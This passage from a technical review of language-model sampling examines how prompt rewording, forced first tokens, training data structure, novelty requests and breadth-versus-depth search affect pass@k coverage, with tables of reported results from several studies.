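Randomly rewording the prompt helps on a given question only if it raises the average success rate on that question. If each attempt draws its wording at random, its chance of success is the average over the wordings, $\bar p$, and at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-\bar p)^n$. A single wording with success rate $\bar p$ would do equally well.

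Across several questions, however, mixing wordings can help even if none is better overall. Suppose one wording succeeds 40% of the time on the first of two questions and almost never on the second, and another wording does the reverse. Ten attempts per question with either wording alone solve about half of the questions on average, while five attempts with each wording solve 92%.

Wang and colleagues' theorem on the benefits of variety covers both kinds of gain. Its main step compares using different wordings with repeating one. If two wordings fail 90% and 20% of the time, one attempt with each fails both times with probability 0.18. If one of the wordings is chosen at random and used for both attempts, both fail with probability 0.425. To extend this comparison to the original prompt, the theorem assumes that no alternative fails much more often than the original. This assumption allows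 alternatives that fail far less often, so the theorem also applies to rewordings that only clarify the question.

According to the theorem, varying the prompt can also reduce the number of questions that stay unsolved after unlimited attempts, but only if some questions have no chance of being solved under the original prompt. This can happen with greedy decoding but not with plain softmax sampling.

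Majority voting picks the most common answer, so varied prompts improve its accuracy only if they make the right answer the most common one. Wang and colleagues found no consistent gain from varied prompts under majority voting, but GuidedSampling raised average accuracy from 32.8% to 35.9%. Naming concepts probably made GuidedSampling's individual attempts better as well as more varied.

### Changing only the first token

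*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* forced DeepSeek-R1 distillations to begin their reasoning with words such as "Okay", "Let" or "To". Depending on the first word, accuracy varied by up to 20% and the length of the reply by a factor of up to 5.8. The question stayed the same, so clearer wording can't explain these differences. "Okay" tended to produce long reasoning with many checks, while "To" tended to produce a short, direct calculation.

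Neither opening was better for every question. An 8-billion-parameter distillation with no required opening answered directly when asked to add 66 and 50 in base 7, and gave 116. When it had to begin with "Okay", it checked its work and gave the right answer, 146. But a smaller distillation that had to begin with "Okay" reasoned its way to Thessaloniki as the capital of Greece, whereas with "The" it answered Athens immediately.

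The paper then compared varying the first token with raising the temperature. To vary the first token, the researchers picked one of the model's eight most likely first tokens at random for each attempt and let the model continue. They tested two models, with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, on GSM8K at several stages of training on mathematical solutions.

| Model and stage | pass@16, varied first token | pass@16, temperature 1.3 | pass@64, varied first token | pass@64, temperature 1.3 |
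|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B, epoch 1 | 81% | 72% | 92% | 88% |
| Qwen 0.5B, epoch 8 | 81% | 80% | 91% | 90% |
| EvoLM 1B, epoch 1 | 47% | 39% | 72% | 66% |
| EvoLM 1B, epoch 8 | 59% | 58% | 79% | 80% |

The researchers conclude that varied first tokens recover suppressed strategies and do more than add randomness. Varied first tokens did better than a higher temperature early in training, which favours this view, but part of that lead arose because the higher temperature made single attempts worse. After one epoch, Qwen got 36% right in one attempt with varied first tokens and 25% at temperature 1.3. The first token is a convenient place to add variety, but by epoch 8 varying it had almost no advantage over a higher temperature in either model. Coverage under ordinary sampling had declined by then, so a special ability to recover lost strategies should have mattered most at that stage.

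### How training narrows or widens coverage

The same paper proposes that coverage falls during training because reasoning datasets usually contain one or a few successful solutions per problem, which seldom explain why the writer chose one approach over another. If the text before the choice doesn't determine it, the model can't learn a sound rule for choosing. It may instead learn an accidental rule and follow it with great confidence.

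The test used puzzles in which a chain of sums leads from a starting variable to a target. Two chains branch off from the start, and only one contains the target. Working forwards required choosing a branch at the first step, but working backwards from the target did not. With backward solutions, coverage quickly became nearly perfect and stayed there. With forward solutions, pass@1 kept improving, but pass@k for larger $k$ rose at first and then fell.

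Both can happen because the trained models became very confident in their choice of branch, including when it was wrong. A model that picks each branch half the time will almost certainly pick the right one at least once in 32 attempts, but a model that picks the wrong branch 99.9% of the time has only a 3% chance of doing so. Shuffling the order of the equations, which doesn't change the problem, could make the trained models choose the other branch.

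Backward solutions avoid the choice of branch, but they also differ from forward ones in other ways, so the researchers added a control. They kept the forward order but began each solution with a sentence that listed the variables the target depends on and named the right branch. Qwen's pass@32 stayed at 99% or 100% throughout training, and its pass@1 rose from 74% to 93%. Forward order alone therefore doesn't cause the loss. Reinforcement learning after one epoch of training on the solutions produced the same contrast between forward and backward solutions.

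A second experiment trained models on GSM8K questions with equal numbers of solutions in ordinary language and in Python code. One dataset had only one kind of solution for each question, and the other had both kinds for each question. The kind of solution has 1 bit of variety in both datasets, and the question accounts for all of it in the first dataset and none of it in the second. Coverage at large $k$ fell sharply with the first dataset and only slightly with the second. Training on the first dataset made the prompt more confining, because the models increasingly used one kind of solution for each question even though nothing in the question made that kind the right one.

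Training can also widen coverage. Handa and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on 10,000 mathematics problems, using solutions from either ordinary sampling or GuidedSampling. The model used 1.67 concepts per question after training on ordinary solutions, and 3.03 after training on guided solutions that also listed the possible concepts. On MATH, the guided version scored about the same as the ordinary version on pass@1 (38.0% versus 37.6%) but much higher on pass@5 (60.1% versus 44.8%). One would expect this pattern from greater variety, which helps mainly when the model has several attempts. On OlympiadBench, training on ordinary solutions lowered pass@5 from 19.6% to 10.8%, while training on guided solutions raised it to 20.5%.

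### Asking for a different answer

If the prompt is the problem, an obvious remedy is to ask for something new. Le Bronnec and Yokota showed the model its earlier outputs before each attempt and told it not to repeat them. They compared this with the same number of independent attempts, in eight combinations of model and settings:

| Task | Average change in distinct useful results | Combinations that improved |
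|---|---|---|
| Molecule design | +16.0% | 6 of 8 |
| Evidence search | +8.3% | 8 of 8 |
| Bug finding | +0.7% | 4 of 8 |
| Medical diagnosis | −7.9% | 1 of 8 |
| Software repair | −11.5% | 0 of 8 |

Asking for novelty helped reliably only in evidence search, where different passages can support different parts of an answer. In molecule design, its effect ranged from −22.0% to +46.5%. In software repair, a model that has already proposed the natural fix may struggle to find another that works, so asking for novelty could push it towards failures. The earlier outputs may also limit what the model tries, as in Akke and colleagues' experiments, where choices stayed close to the past results in the prompt.

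An output can also be new without being useful. For each task, Le Bronnec and Yokota picked the five configurations whose outputs differed most on the surface. Across the five tasks, only 11 of these 25 configurations were also among the five with the most distinct useful results for their task.

### When breadth or depth pays

Once a model has produced a few attempts, it can spend the rest of its budget on new starts or on developing the best one. *Know Thy Reasoner* analyses this choice for a budget of $N$ attempts. A fraction $\alpha$ goes to exploration, and the rest goes to the best strategy found, which has share $\pi_*$ and success rate $\theta_*$. This beats independent sampling if

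$$\alpha\le 1-\frac1R,\qquad R=\frac{\ln(1-\theta_*)}{\ln(1-\bar\theta)}$$

The exploration must also include enough attempts to find the strategy, which takes longer the rarer the strategy is.

Under wording A above, the model uses strategy Y in 10% of attempts and succeeds in 50% of those, compared with 14% of attempts overall. That makes $R$ about 4.6, so up to 78% of the budget may go to exploration. Finding Y with 95% probability takes 29 attempts, which fits within that limit if the budget is at least 37 attempts, but not if it is 16. The analysis also assumes that the model can tell which strategy is best, which is often the hard part.

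The paper tested eight models on 1,024 of the hardest problems in DeepMath, a mathematics dataset. Independent sampling used 16 attempts. The alternative generated 32 short openings, kept the six most different ones, and used the remaining attempts to develop them. It developed them either by branching at uncertain tokens or by having the model criticise a wrong attempt and try again.

| Model | Independent attempts | Branching | Self-criticism |
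|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, base | 90.0% | 63.8% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, instruction-trained | 91.2% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, reinforcement learning | 68.9% | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B, base | 85.1% | 90.7% | 88.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B, instruction-trained | 68.0% | 81.5% | 80.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B, reinforcement learning | 72.0% | 83.0% | 78.1% |
| Nemotron 3 30B, base | 92.8% | 77.3% | 83.2% |
| Nemotron 3 30B, further trained | 49.9% | 64.4% | 69.4% |

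The researchers conclude that base models need breadth and further-trained models benefit from depth. In separate measurements, base models gave more varied replies than instruction-trained models in all three families, which supports the idea behind this conclusion, although much of that variety was in wrong answers. The OLMo base model is an exception, because depth helped it. The large gain for the further-trained Nemotron is partly due to ordinary attempts running out of tokens.

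The alternative used refinement and also began from deliberately different openings, so some of the gain in the further-trained models could come from the varied openings. A condition with six varied openings and no refinement would separate the two effects.

It also matters whether a method searches over answers or over prompts. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, classify tree-search methods by what each point in the tree contains. In some methods it is a partial chain of thought or a single step, and the search extends it. In others it is a complete solution, and the search rewrites it. The question and prompt are given from the start, and the tree grows from what the model writes in response. GuidedSampling searches over prompts instead, since each new concept changes the probabilities of all the answers that follow. (Self-criticism falls in between, because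 the criticism becomes part of the input for the next attempt.)

If a search over answers to the same prompt finds a strategy that ordinary sampling misses, the prompt wasn't limiting the model very strongly. If the model finds the strategy only under a new prompt, with the same number of attempts, that is evidence that the original prompt confined it. Comparing tree search with a single greedy reply can't show which is the case, because tree search generates far more text. Wei and colleagues report that one family of tree-search methods often gains 10% to 40% over greedy decoding in mathematics and programming, but independent sampling with the same budget would also have improved on greedy decoding.
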